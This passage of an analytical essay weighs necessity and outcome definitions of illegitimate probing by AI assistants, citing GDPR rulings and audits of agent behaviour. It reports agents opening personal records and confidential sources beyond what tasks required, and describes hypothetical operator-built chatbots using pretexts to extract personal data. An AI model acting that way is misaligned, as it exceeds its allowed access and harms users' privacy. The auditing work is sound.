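Under the necessity definition, a question is illegitimate, whatever the motive for asking it, if the assistant could help the user equally well without the answer or with a less revealing one. The weather chatbot's question about who will be travelling is therefore illegitimate, while the hotel assistant's is legitimate.

The condition about less revealing answers rules out useful questions that ask for more than the task requires. A hotel may need to know whether a guest can climb stairs, but it doesn't need to know that she has multiple sclerosis.

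### A title for every passenger

This definition comes from the legal principle of data minimisation. Article 5(1)(c) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes for which an organisation uses it. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, quotes the same words in its guidance and tells organisations to identify the minimum they need and hold no more.

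The EU's highest court read this requirement strictly in January 2025, in Mousse (C-394/23). SNCF Connect, which sells French train tickets online, made every customer choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame". Mousse, an association, complained to the French data protection authority, which rejected the complaint in 2021 because it considered the title necessary to perform the company's contract with the passenger. Mousse challenged that decision before France's Council of State, which asked the European court how to interpret the GDPR.

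*GDPR and rail transport* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, states that a company can rely on the contract only if the data are "objectively indispensable" for performing it properly. A summary in the court's case-law digest adds that there must be no workable, less intrusive alternative. The judges accepted that a railway has to write to its customers, for example to send a ticket or warn them about a changed train, and that polite forms of address may be part of this. But SNCF Connect could greet everyone in the same neutral way, so it didn't need their titles. It didn't need titles for personalised marketing either, because first names and surnames would do.

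The Council of State had also asked whether it mattered that customers could later object to the use of their title. The judges replied that this had no bearing on whether the company needed the title. An operator might similarly defend a chatbot's question by saying that users can ignore it. That makes the question less of an imposition than a required field on a form, but it doesn't show that the assistant needed the answer.

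Article 5(1)(c) measures necessity against the organisation's own purposes, so a shop that openly collects incomes to choose adverts could argue that it needs them, although it would still have to justify the purpose. The necessity definition measures every question against the help the user asked for, which is closer to the contract test in Mousse but more lenient. A hotel can book a room without asking whether the guest is a light sleeper, so her answer isn't indispensable, but it would let the hotel help her better by choosing a quiet room.

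### What an answer is worth

We can turn "better help" into a calculation with the value of information, a measure from decision theory. It is the expected quality of the assistant's best response after the reply, minus the expected quality of its best response now:

V = E[maxₓ Q(x|c,R)] − maxₓ Q(x|c)

Here x is a possible response, such as recommending a particular hotel, and Q is its expected quality. As in the formula for how much a question leaks, c is everything the assistant already knows and R is the user's reply. The assistant picks the best response for each possible reply, and E averages the expected quality of these responses, weighted by how likely each reply is.

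Suppose a user asks for a hotel in Lisbon. Half of users want somewhere cheap, half want somewhere comfortable, and nothing in the message shows which this user wants. If the assistant guesses, it picks a suitable hotel 50 per cent of the time. If it first asks for the trip's spending limit, it picks a suitable one 90 per cent of the time. If it asks about monthly income instead, it does so 80 per cent of the time, because some well-paid people like hostels and some low-paid people will spend more for an anniversary.

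| Question | Suitable hotel | Value of the answer | What the user reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 | Nothing more |
| Spending limit for the trip | 90% | 40 points | A clue to income |
| Monthly income | 80% | 30 points | Income |

A question passes if its value is worth the time and annoyance of asking, and no question that reveals less about the user has a similar value. The income question fails, even though 30 points is a large gain, because asking about the spending limit helps the assistant more and reveals less about the user. The assistant could still ask about income afterwards if the answer would help enough, but few people would think it worth asking just to raise the figure from 90 to 91 per cent.

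Somebody has to decide what counts as "similar". If the income question brought the figure to 92 per cent, it would pass for an auditor who tolerates a loss of at most one point to protect privacy, but fail for one who tolerates up to five. The result depends even more on the task. If knowing a user's income raises a mortgage assistant's share of suitable recommendations from 20 to 85 per cent, while asking how much the user wants to borrow raises it only to 40, the income question passes easily.

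The less revealing option can be a set of choices instead of a question. The hotel assistant could show one cheap and one comfortable hotel and let the user pick, which would serve nearly everyone without asking about money.

In theory, information never has negative value, because an ideal assistant can ignore useless replies, though they may distract a real one. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, took 384 requests that each contained five personal details, removed one detail at a time, and had an AI judge score the responses. Removing social details from practical tasks lowered the score by 14.25, but removing financial details from requests for information raised it by 0.56. The score has no natural unit, and the 0.56 rise may be noise.

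When the researchers replaced real health details in practical tasks with invented ones, the responses scored 14.04 lower than when they deleted the details. People sometimes lie to an assistant that asks too much, as they did in the trial by Zhan and colleagues, so an intrusive question can leave the assistant worse informed than no question at all.

### An audit of what agents look up

To judge a whole conversation, an auditor needs to know its minimum scope, the least personal information the assistant needs to do the task properly. Anything the assistant acquires beyond that is over-collection. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) defined the minimum scope of 1,182 tasks in 16 fields, including healthcare, finance and education. It then tested ten AI agents, assistants that can use tools to search a database or open a file, on those tasks.

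For each task, the researchers listed what the finished work had to contain and which sources, fields, dates and file formats it required. They kept each item only if the agent could not complete the task correctly without it, and left out facts that would only confirm a result or add background. When a task had several acceptable routes, they checked that at least one worked. They settled all this before running any agent, so they couldn't adjust the scope to suit the results.

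The tasks use invented records. In one, a hospital agent has to report two blood sugar measurements. It can request only those two fields or the patient's whole record, which includes a national identity number and a home address. In another, an agent has to check a shopper's loyalty points and whether her order has arrived. If it also opens her list of purchases, it finds prenatal vitamins and baby furniture.

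Every agent over-collected, in between 6.77 and 51.95 per cent of tasks. The table shows five of them.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Tasks with over-collection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.48% | 6.77% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.76% | 27.75% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.70% | 20.56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.03% | 48.22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.46% | 51.95% |

Agents that completed more tasks generally over-collected more, with a rank correlation of 0.818 (1 would be a perfect match). Counting only completed tasks changes the rates little (7.61 per cent for Llama 3.2 3B and 53.91 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4), so weak agents did not have low rates only because they gave up before opening anything. Good work does not require over-collection, since GPT-5.1 completed almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 and over-collected less than half as often. The correlation is based on only ten agents, all now old,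 and may not hold for current models.

The agents also readily revealed what they had read. After each task, the researchers switched off the tools and asked a follow-up question about a protected fact. Claude Sonnet 4 then revealed such a fact in about 88 per cent of the tasks where it had over-collected. Instructing agents beforehand to protect personal data helped only partly, as more than half of the over-collection remained in each of the five agents that received this instruction.

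This audit covered tool calls, not questions to users, so the figure of 51.95 per cent doesn't measure how often Claude Sonnet 4 asks people for information it doesn't need. Unlike a database, which returns whatever the agent requests, a person can refuse a question or answer it vaguely. Zhang and colleagues also built their tasks so that an unnecessary file or field was always available.

The method does carry over. Before reading any transcripts, an auditor of a hotel assistant could list what a booking needs (dates, number of guests, beds, price limit, access needs) and justify each item by showing what would go wrong without it. A question about the guest's employer would fall outside the scope. But the auditor might not want to adopt the rule against facts that only confirm a result, because a pharmacist, for example, has good reason to check a customer's allergies a second time.

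### The minimum depends on the model

How much an assistant needs to know also depends on how capable it is. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, measured this using details people had already put in their messages. They tested nine models on 315 everyday requests from real chatbot conversations and 218 multiple-choice questions about medicine and law.

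Their software could keep each detail, delete it, or replace it with something vaguer, such as "a city in the U.S." for "New York". It first tried deleting or replacing each detail on its own, and kept the detail if neither change let the model do well enough. Then it started from the most heavily censored version of the message and restored details step by step, trying the more private versions first, until the model did well enough. On the multiple-choice questions, the model had to choose the right answer five times in a row. On the everyday requests, another model had to judge the response as good as the response to the full message.

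GPT-5 could handle the everyday requests with 85.7 per cent of the details deleted and another 8.6 per cent made vaguer. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model small enough to run on a phone, could do without only 19.3 per cent and needed 69.7 per cent unchanged. Larger models didn't always need fewer details. Exaone Deep, with 32 billion parameters, could do without 60.4 per cent, compared with 69.9 per cent for a Qwen model with 7 billion.

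These figures probably understate how much information the users' tasks required. After a model responded to an everyday request, the software put the deleted details back into the response. If a user wanted a letter to her landlord, the model could address it to a placeholder, so the landlord's name counted as unnecessary even though the finished letter needed it. An assistant could likewise leave a blank for the user to fill in instead of asking for the name.

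Zhou and colleagues also had the models predict, without trial and error, which details they could leave out. Most predictions kept more than the search had found GPT-5 needed, and on the medical questions nearly all did. The models tended to make a detail vaguer when they could have deleted it. Some predictions hid more than the search had and still led to a good response, so the search hadn't always found the minimum.

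An assistant that misjudges what it needs may ask for unnecessary information without anyone having bad intentions. For the same reason, its own explanation of why it needs an answer is weak evidence that it does. Newer models may predict better than these, which are at least a year old.

The minimum information an assistant needs depends on its model, so the same question can be necessary on one travel site and unnecessary on another that runs a better model. A company could therefore justify extra questions by choosing a worse model. An auditor could prevent this by comparing the assistant with a good model that the company could reasonably have used. That wouldn't always be best for users, though, because a small model running on the user's own phone may have to ask more questions but can keep the answers on the phone.

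### When an assistant asks too little

Suppose 10,000 people tell a health assistant that they have a headache, and ten of them have a bleed in the brain. If the assistant asks nothing and advises everyone to rest, it gives the right advice to 9,990 people. If it asks whether the pain came on suddenly, nine of the ten say yes, and so do 200 people who are in no danger. Sending all 209 to hospital would save the nine, but the assistant would be wrong about 201 people instead of ten, because it would send 200 unnecessarily and miss one bleed.

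If we score the assistant by its share of right answers, it does best to ignore the reply, so the question adds nothing and fails the test, which is plainly the wrong result. If we instead count a missed bleed as 1,000 times as bad as a needless trip to hospital, the question cuts total harm from 10,000 to 1,200 and passes. The necessity definition therefore works for rare dangers only if the measure of quality accounts for how bad each mistake is.

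HealthBench, a set of test conversations that OpenAI published in 2025, reflects the same concern. It scores assistants against criteria written by physicians, and one of its themes, context seeking, gives credit for asking about missing details that matter to the advice. An assistant that never asked questions would avoid over-collection but score badly on this theme. But HealthBench scores a single response, so it can reward a sensible question without checking whether the assistant would use the answer well. Its scores also measure physicians' judgement of a response, not harm to patients. Collecting too little information is a legal problem as well, since Article 5(1)(c) requires data to be "adequate" as well as limited.

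An assistant can replace some health questions with conditional advice. If a woman asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back, the assistant can reply that she should speak to a pharmacist first if she might be pregnant. She gets the warning without having to tell a chatbot about a pregnancy. This works for one or two conditions, but a reply that covered ten would be so long that she might not finish it.

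An assistant that avoids asking questions may also get the answer from a confidential source instead. *PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 55 tasks, each with three ways to obtain one missing fact. An agent booking a ride from an airport, for example, could ask the user which terminal she would arrive at, check a public flight tracker, or open her private travel account, which also contained her passport details. Across five models, agents opened the confidential source in an average of 30 per cent of successful runs. When agents were told the user was unavailable, the figure rose to 45 per cent, although the public source still had the answer.

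A rule against unnecessary questions should therefore compare each question with what the assistant would look up instead. Biéchy and colleagues assumed that asking the user was always the least intrusive option, even when it meant requesting a photograph or a voice recording, and many users would surely disagree. Their results do suggest that operators can reduce the use of confidential records by labelling each source by how intrusive it is. A general instruction to prefer the least intrusive source reduced that use by only about one percentage point, but adding labels brought the reduction to about 15 points.

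### Averages, pairs and open-ended requests

A question can be worth asking even if the answer turns out to make no difference. If one hotel guest in 20 needs a cot, "Do you need a cot?" changes nothing for the other 19, so judging the question in hindsight would make it unnecessary 95 per cent of the time. A fair test depends on what the assistant could expect when it asked. The value of information meets this test because it is calculated from the probabilities before the reply.

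What an assistant could expect a user to need depends on what the user has already said. A man who has said he is going to a conference by himself is very unlikely to need a cot, so asking him about one fails the test. A paper form has to ask everyone the same questions, but a chatbot can use what he has just written to leave this one out.

Judging questions one at a time can also mislead an auditor. Suppose a woman asks whether her two medicines are safe to take together. Either name alone is almost no help to the assistant, so each question looks worthless on its own, but the assistant can answer her once it has both. Liu and colleagues found a milder form of this effect. Removing a person's health details and interests together lowered the score by 6.05 more than the sum of the drops from removing each separately, probably because the two often explained each other. Other details overlapped,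 so having one made the other less useful. An auditor therefore has to test sets of answers as well as single ones.

Open-ended requests are harder to judge. If someone writes "Help me get my life in order", her debts, marriage, sleep and job could all be relevant, and almost any fact about her could improve the advice. Most of these facts will turn out not to matter, as in Wan and colleagues' exercise task, but an assistant meeting a new user doesn't know which ones will.

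The assistant can narrow a broad task before it asks for anything personal. If it asks "Would you like to start with money, work or home?", the user's answer reveals little about her and makes most other questions unnecessary for now. If she chooses money, questions about her debts meet the necessity test, but questions about her marriage have to wait until they bear on her debts. The assistant could also begin with general advice and let her decide what to add. Neither approach establishes the exact minimum the assistant needs to know, but both let her set the limits. An assistant that asks about her marriage, sleep and job in its first message can't claim that those questions were necessary.

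### Can friendliness be necessary?

A strict reading of the necessity definition rules out all small talk, which is wrong for a companion app. The service such an app provides to the man whose wife has left him is conversation, so a question that improves the conversation can be necessary in the same way that a hotel's question about dates is.

A chatbot should still prefer less revealing questions. After Tom says that he is covering night shifts, it can ask whether he has managed to get any sleep or which hospital he works at. Both questions keep the conversation going, and the one about sleep is at least as kind. Knowing the hospital's name wouldn't help the chatbot show sympathy, so asking for it fails this standard, whatever the chatbot's motives.

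Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a companion needs something to respond to more than it needs exact facts. Removing health details from personalised conversations lowered the score by 5.78 points, but replacing them with invented details lowered it by 1.64 points less than that. The AI judge may simply favour responses that sound personal, and users might feel differently. Still, a man can get comfort from talking about his divorce even if he changes his wife's name.

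Park, Park and Seo found that friendliness can also lead to better help, so a coach may need some rapport to do its job, though a ticket seller rarely does. People may still prefer a friendly ticket seller, but the reasoning in Mousse applies here too. The judges accepted courtesy as part of the service and objected only to collecting personal data for the sake of courtesy. So an assistant can say "Have a lovely time in Lisbon" without asking who is going.

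Treating conversation as a service is risky because the operator may measure its quality by its length. Almost any personal question would then count as necessary if it kept people talking. A better measure would be whether users are glad afterward that they had the conversation, though lonely users might say so about a great many conversations.

### Who decides what is necessary

The definition is attractive mainly because an auditor can test it without establishing anyone's intent. She can rerun a transcript several times with the user's answer to a question and several times without it, then compare the results. If the assistant's shortlist of washing machines is just as good without the user's income, the income question was unnecessary. The test also catches poorly designed assistants that nobody meant to pry, such as a travel chatbot that asks for the user's nationality before giving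 a weather forecast.

The result still depends on the standard she tests against. In Mousse, the French regulator and the European judges agreed about how the company used customers' titles but disagreed about how much a proper train service requires.

Operators have an obvious reason to set that standard generously. A site that sells hotel rooms can call itself a "personal travel companion" and use that description to justify asking about the customer's marriage. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the operator set the minimum scope together with a privacy reviewer or an expert in the field, and that the agent never set its own, but this helps only if the reviewer can reject what the operator proposes.

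Software that enforces necessity can run into the same problem. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) presents a program that checks what an agent is about to send to an outside service and removes what the service doesn't need. A weather service, for instance, receives the name of a city instead of the address of the user's cancer clinic. The program relies partly on each service's own list of the information it needs, and a service could list more than that. The program therefore flags any service that declares every field necessary. An auditor could be equally suspicious of an operator whose minimum scope includes every question its assistant asks.

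Even an honest minimum scope limits only what an assistant asks, not what it does with the answer. The offer of counselling was a pretext that made the chatbot's question look necessary, because a chatbot does need the hospital's name to check what that hospital provides. An auditor could reply that the chatbot never checked, or that it could have told Tom to ask his manager. But she could not use necessity to object to a hotel clerk whom a nappy company pays for the names of guests with babies. When he asks a guest whether she needs a cot, he has to know so that he can prepare the room, no vaguer question would do, and she is glad he asked.

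## Should the outcome define illegitimate probing?

Under the outcome definition, a question is illegitimate if the answer reveals a personal attribute. But "reveals" can mean either that the user stated the attribute or that somebody could infer it. People who worry about privacy are often also concerned about later consequences, such as a company selling the answer or the user losing a job over it.

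### Four outcomes of one conversation

Suppose the health assistant that asked a woman when her nausea was worst (in the mornings, for about three weeks) also asks whether she has any long-term conditions and whether she handles food at work. She says she has asthma and is a school cook. These questions are useful too, because some asthma medicines can cause nausea and a cook with a stomach bug should stay at home.

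The operator deletes the answer about asthma but keeps the other two and uses them to choose adverts. A week later, an advert for maternity clothes appears on her screen at work. Her manager sees it, guesses that she is pregnant and doesn't renew her contract.

| Her answer | Attribute disclosed | Attribute inferable | Kept and used for adverts | Harmed her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick in the mornings | No | Yes (pregnancy) | Yes | Yes |
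| Asthma | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| School cook | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each outcome makes a different set of questions illegitimate. If the test is disclosure, the questions about her conditions and her job are illegitimate, but the one about timing is not, because she never said she was pregnant. If the test is whether someone could infer an attribute, all three are illegitimate. If the test is storage and use, the questions about timing and her job are illegitimate. If the test is harm, only the question about timing is.

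Disclosures are the easiest outcome to count, but counting them misses the answer that lost her the job. Inferability includes that answer, but also nearly everything else she said. Storage and use depend on what the operator did afterwards, which the transcript doesn't show. Most people care about harm, but it comes late and depends on luck. If harm were the test, the same question would have been legitimate had her manager been at lunch.

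If she is not pregnant, the manager guessed wrong, and a test that counts only correct inferences would show no leak in her first answer, even though she still lost her job.

### The case for judging results

A user's exposure doesn't depend on why the assistant asked. A thief who steals a transcript learns the same things from it whether the assistant was honest or built to collect data.

Outcomes are also easier to measure than motives. *InferPriv* could compare assistants without reading a company's emails or deciding what a proper service requires. An operator judged by outcomes can't excuse itself by keeping its instructions vague, and it has a reason to fix an assistant that collects too much by accident.

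An outcome measure can also cover a whole conversation. An assistant might have a good reason for each of twenty questions, and someone who checks them one at a time may approve them all, but the answers together could still identify the user and her illness.

### Inferred facts in European law

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has accepted part of this argument. Article 9 of the GDPR forbids organisations to process data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and certain other sensitive matters unless an exception applies. In three judgments, the court has held that this protection extends to sensitive facts that people never stated.

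In August 2022, the CJEU decided Case C-184/20, which was about a Lithuanian law on conflicts of interest. Heads of publicly funded bodies had to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. Readers can often deduce someone's sexual orientation from a partner's name, even though the name isn't sensitive in itself. The court rejected the argument that data must have a more direct link to health or sexual orientation to be protected because the GDPR refers to data "concerning" these, but to data "revealing" some other facts. That reading would have left people without protection against indirect disclosure.

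They also said that combining the published details could make the intrusion more serious by giving a detailed picture of someone's private life. They doubted that the commission needed to publish the names, because it could have listed the interests of "a spouse" or "a partner" instead.

The CJEU's *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, July 2023), a dispute between Facebook's owner and the German competition authority, dealt partly with what a social network can learn when its users visit websites or apps connected with a sensitive subject. The court held that the prohibition applies regardless of whether the information is correct or the company was trying to obtain it. On that reasoning, it wouldn't matter that the school cook's manager had guessed wrongly or that the assistant had asked about her nausea only to help.

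The CJEU repeated both points in October 2024 in *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23). A German pharmacy used Amazon to sell non-prescription medicines that only pharmacies may sell. A competitor sued, arguing that the pharmacy was processing health data without customers' explicit consent. Customers had entered only their names, addresses and orders, and some were presumably buying for other people. Advocate General Szpunar, an adviser to the court, had suggested that these were not health data (Fratini, 2024), but the judges disagreed. They held that the data counted as health data because someone could link a person to a medicine and its uses by "collation or deduction", even if it was only probable that the customer was the patient.

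On this reasoning, an answer such as "in the mornings, for about three weeks" could count as health data, although none of the three cases involved a chatbot. The judges did not say how probable an inference has to be. In the earlier example of step-free access, answering yes raised the probability of a mobility impairment to 57 per cent under one wording of the question and 18 per cent under another. It isn't clear whether either would be high enough.

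The judgments support defining illegitimate probing by its outcome less strongly than they may seem to. They settle which data deserve extra protection, but an organisation may still process those data if an exception applies. The CJEU mentioned two that might apply to a pharmacy: the customer's explicit consent, and processing necessary to provide healthcare. So even when the result of a question makes stricter rules apply, whether the organisation has broken them depends on consent or necessity.

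### Questions that are likely to elicit an answer

Employers in the United States have to consider what answer a question is likely to get before they ask it. The Americans with Disabilities Act generally forbids them to ask job applicants about disabilities before making an offer. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the Act's employment rules, defines a disability-related inquiry as a question or series of questions "likely to elicit" information about a disability. Under its guidance, this covers asking which prescription drugs an employee takes but not asking "How are you?"

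This is a test of likely effect, and its result can differ from that of a test of actual outcome. The employer is responsible for what it could expect when it asked. If it asks an applicant about his prescriptions, it has made a disability-related inquiry even if he says that he takes none. If it asks "How are you?" and he describes his chemotherapy, it has learned about his cancer without making such an inquiry.

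A question that is likely to reveal a disability can still be necessary, as when an airline asks a pilot about seizures. The Act addresses necessity separately, by allowing employers to ask existing employees disability-related questions that are job-related and consistent with business necessity.

The same approach would suit assistants in some ways. A question's average leak, calculated before the user replies, measures its likely effect. An operator could use this measure to compare two wordings before any user sees them, but could learn the actual outcomes only after people had revealed something.

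The answer a question is likely to get depends on who asks it and when. A manager who asks "How are you?" in a corridor usually hears "Fine, thanks." When a companion app asks a lonely man the same thing at midnight, he may tell it about his drinking. If the app has a record of him answering at length the last three times, a revealing answer is even more predictable. An operator therefore can't approve a list of questions as harmless once and use it everywhere.

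### Ordinary conversations already reveal a great deal

The main objection to an outcome definition is that people often tell chatbots about themselves. *Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026) studied 100,342 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot had shared through public links. A language model searched the users' messages for 44 kinds of private information, from home addresses to passwords, and found at least one kind in 8,131 conversations, or 8.1 per cent. Locations were the most common, and health details made up only about 3 per cent of the disclosures.

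The true rate is probably higher. Three privacy experts checked 200 of the conversations. They found private information in 69 of the 83 that the model had flagged, but also in 31 of the 117 that it had not. If those 117 were typical of all the unflagged conversations, the share with private information would be about 31 per cent instead of 8. The search also left out religion, politics and sexual orientation, because the researchers thought these too subjective to judge reliably.

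Shared conversations aren't a random sample either. People may share a chat about a recipe but not one about their divorce, so Mollaeefar and colleagues regard their rates as a lower bound for chats in general. But this selection could also push the rates up, for instance if people often send friends chats in which they drafted a CV.

Long conversations contained private information more often. The researchers split these into pieces of about 15,000 characters for the model to read. Of the 2,036 conversations with more than one piece, 20 per cent contained something private, and among those with more than 12 pieces the share was often close to half or higher. Users may become less careful as they go on, but this increase isn't evidence that they do, because longer conversations also give them more chances to reveal something. If every piece had an 8 per cent chance of containing private information,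 regardless of what came before it, a conversation of 12 pieces would have a 63 per cent chance.

The timing of the disclosures is better evidence. In the long conversations, 60 per cent came in the last quarter of the user's messages and only 12.6 per cent in the first. Users may have come to trust the chatbot, or they may have left the specific details of their problem until late, as the researchers acknowledge. The 1,182 disclosures came from 407 conversations, so a few very revealing conversations could account for much of the pattern.

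The researchers removed the chatbots' replies before the search, so the results don't show how many disclosures were answers to a chatbot's question. Some users surely volunteered their address to put it at the top of a letter. If disclosure alone made a conversation illegitimate, the operator would be at fault even in those cases. Counting only answers to questions would be fairer, but the health assistant would still be at fault for asking about asthma.

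### Which inferences do people accept?

An outcome definition might avoid this problem by counting only results that users don't want. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (May 2026) asked 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States how they felt about inferences that software drew from their own chat histories. The software showed which messages each inference came from. Each participant chose six inferences that stood out, and the software added six that it rated as sensitive. Participants rated 215 inferences in total.

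Participants were mostly comfortable with the inferences, with an average rating of 4.0 out of 5, and more curious than upset. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. One woman, on reading that she might be socially isolated, said, "Oh, my God, it knows." People were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences when they were also surprising, rating the 23 surprising ones 1.74 for comfort on average and the 12 unsurprising ones 3.17.

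Participants didn't welcome every accurate inference. They rated 166 inferences as accurate, but thought 23 of these were not useful for the system to know. They were uncomfortable with 15 accurate inferences and 22 inaccurate ones, such as when the system wrongly attributed a detail from a pasted job advert to the participant. A measure that counts only accurate inferences would miss those 22.

Who would use the inference mattered most. Average comfort was 3.75 when the AI company would use it to improve later conversations, 2.58 when advertisers would use it to choose adverts, and 2.34 when outside tools would use it to act on the user's behalf. Each scenario paired a recipient with a purpose, so the ratings can't show whether people minded the recipient or the purpose. They do suggest that the school cook might be happy for the assistant to suspect a pregnancy and recommend a test, but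 object to the advert.

Acceptance can therefore help separate welcome personalisation from harmful use, at least for people who know what is happening. The averages come from 18 people, mostly young and familiar with AI, so they are only a rough guide to what other users would accept. Relying on comfort is also risky because surprise makes people uncomfortable, so a company could improve its ratings by profiling users so routinely that they are no longer surprised.

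### Can people foresee what others will infer?

People can't meaningfully approve an inference if they don't realise anyone could make it. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed each of 240 American adults four short texts and asked which of eight attributes a language model could infer from each. Every text pointed to one attribute. Participants identified it 48 per cent of the time on average, but the rate varied from 67 per cent for location to 21 per cent for occupation. Only 8 per cent got all four right, and 14 per cent missed all four.

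The researchers put random guessing at 40 per cent, because two of the five possible answers counted as saying that the inference was likely. Answering "very likely" every time would have scored 100 per cent, so the researchers also calculated a score that gave half its weight to ruling out the other seven attributes. On this score, random guessing would again get 0.4, and answering "very unlikely" to everything would get 0.5. People averaged 0.58, only a little better.

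After learning which attribute the text revealed, participants tried to rewrite it to hide the clue. Only 28 per cent of their rewrites worked, compared with 50 per cent of ChatGPT's. Many people changed the phrasing but left the clue in place. In one text, the writer reported getting more respect for "driving them around" after turning 30, and a model inferred that the writer was a taxi driver. A participant changed the phrase to giving people rides, and the model still made the same inference.

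Some of these inferences are questionable, since many people who drive others aren't taxi drivers. A language model wrote the texts, so participants may have cared less about an invented person's secrets than they would about their own. They also knew to look for clues, which should have made the clues easier to spot than in ordinary life. Someone answering a health assistant's questions is thinking about her stomach, so her answering without objection tells us little about whether she accepts what the operator can infer.

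### Counting only the excess

A better version of the outcome definition counts only the exposure that an assistant adds beyond what the task normally involves. We can call this excess exposure:

excess exposure = average leak under this assistant − average leak under a reference assistant

Both averages must cover the same tasks and the same kinds of users. The leak can be measured in bits or as the share of users about whom an observer learns a particular attribute. In the earlier hotel example, honest assistants learned in 80 per cent of bookings whether the guest had children, and probing assistants learned this in 95 per cent. The probing assistants therefore have an excess exposure of 15 percentage points, and the honest ones have none.

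The comparison must involve similar users because baselines can differ widely. In the data from Mollaeefar and colleagues, 37 per cent of Copilot conversations were flagged for private information, compared with 10 per cent for Gemini and 7 per cent for ChatGPT. The 30-point gap between Copilot and ChatGPT doesn't show that Copilot asked for more, because the people who shared Copilot chats may have used it for different things. An auditor could avoid this problem by assigning users to the two assistants at random.

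The result can depend on the choice of reference. Suppose three parties each choose a reference for the hotel assistant that learns about children in 95 per cent of bookings.

| Who chooses | Reference | How often it learns about children | Excess exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A privacy campaigner | A form that asks only for dates | 10% | 85 points |
| An independent auditor | An assistant that asks what the room requires | 80% | 15 points |
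| The operator | A rival that also sells family details | 94% | 1 point |

The campaigner's form would have left some families without a cot, so the reference has to do the job about as well as the assistant under test. For the same reason, an assistant shouldn't lose marks for asking a useful question that the reference leaves out. For example, a health assistant may save a life by asking whether a headache came on suddenly, even though the question exposes more about the user than the reference would.

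When the reference also over-collects, its excess cancels out part of the excess of the assistant under test, as the operator's choice shows. Among the agents that Zhang and colleagues audited, Claude Sonnet 4 over-collected in about 52 per cent of tasks. With GPT-5.1 as the reference, Claude Sonnet 4's excess is only about 31 points, and GPT-5.1 shows no excess even though it also over-collects. If every company used the industry average as its reference, they could all collect more each year without any of them showing an excess.

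An auditor can prevent this by building the reference from a minimum scope that covers only the information the task requires. That brings back the disagreements about necessity, including who sets the scope and how good the help has to be. But the auditor no longer has to rule on every question. One unnecessary question that reveals almost nothing hardly changes an assistant's excess exposure, while ten small questions that together reveal an illness would increase it.

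The auditor also has to decide which outcome to count. The hotel clerk paid by a nappy company hears the same answers as an honest clerk, so the hotel can infer nothing more from them. The auditor will see a difference between the clerks only if she counts the names passed to outside companies, which requires the company's records as well as the conversations.

Even with a fair reference, excess exposure measures an assistant's behavior over many conversations, not in a single one. Over 1,000 bookings, the probing hotel assistant learns whether 950 guests have children, while an honest one would have learned this about 800 or so. The auditor can say that about 150 guests revealed something they would otherwise have kept to themselves, but she can't identify them.

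## How many false alarms does each definition imply?

A detector has no false-positive rate until someone chooses a definition of illegitimate probing, because the definition determines which flags are mistakes. For example, flagging the travel chatbot that clumsily asks all users for their nationality is correct under the necessity definition but a false alarm under the intent definition.

Researchers usually pick one definition and count errors against it. *The Siren Song of LLMs*, for example, treats manipulative behaviour as a dark pattern whether or not anyone intended it. If a participant flagged a manipulative question that training had produced by accident, the flag would be correct under that definition but a false alarm under the intent definition. No published study seems to have applied the intent, necessity and outcome definitions to the same conversations, so showing how far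 their error rates can differ requires an invented example.

### One set of conversations, three standards

The numbers in this example are made up. An auditor has 100,000 conversations, and in 500 of them the operator seeks personal data for its own purposes. Under the intent definition, those 500 are illegitimate and the other 99,500 are legitimate.

The auditor can't see the operators' plans, so she tries two rules that use only the transcripts. The necessity rule flags any conversation with a question that the task doesn't seem to require. It flags 8,000 conversations, including 400 of the 500. The outcome rule flags any conversation in which an answer seems to reveal a personal attribute. It flags 40,000, including 450 of the 500.

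When conversations are classified by intent, the necessity rule raises 7,600 false alarms. Its false-positive rate, the share of legitimate conversations that it wrongly flags, is 7,600/99,500, or 7.6 per cent. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 400/8,000, or 5 per cent. The outcome rule has a false-positive rate of 39.7 per cent and a precision of 1.1 per cent, only about twice the 0.5 per cent expected from flagging conversations at random.

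The outcome rule finds 50 more of the deliberate cases but raises 32,000 more flags, or 640 per extra case. At five minutes per transcript, the auditor would read for about 53 hours to reach each extra case. Even then, she might not recognise it, because the proof may be in the operator's records.

Now suppose she judges the same flags by whether the question was necessary. A panel works out the minimum scope of every task and finds that 9,000 of the conversations contain an unnecessary question. The necessity rule flagged 7,200 of these, including the 400 deliberate cases and 6,800 of the 7,600 that counted as false alarms under the previous definition. The other 800 flags are still false alarms. The rule hasn't changed, but its false-positive rate falls to 0.9 per cent and its precision rises to 90 per cent.

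The table adds the outcome standard, on the assumption that 42,000 conversations really do reveal a personal attribute.

| Standard | Truly illegitimate | Rule | Correct flags | False-positive rate | Precision | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | 500 | Necessity | 400 of 8,000 | 7.6% | 5% | 80% |
| Intent | 500 | Outcome | 450 of 40,000 | 39.7% | 1.1% | 90% |
| Necessity | 9,000 | Necessity | 7,200 of 8,000 | 0.9% | 90% | 80% |
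| Necessity | 9,000 | Outcome | 6,000 of 40,000 | 37.4% | 15% | 67% |
| Outcome | 42,000 | Necessity | 6,000 of 8,000 | 3.4% | 75% | 14% |
| Outcome | 42,000 | Outcome | 38,000 of 40,000 | 3.4% | 95% | 90% |

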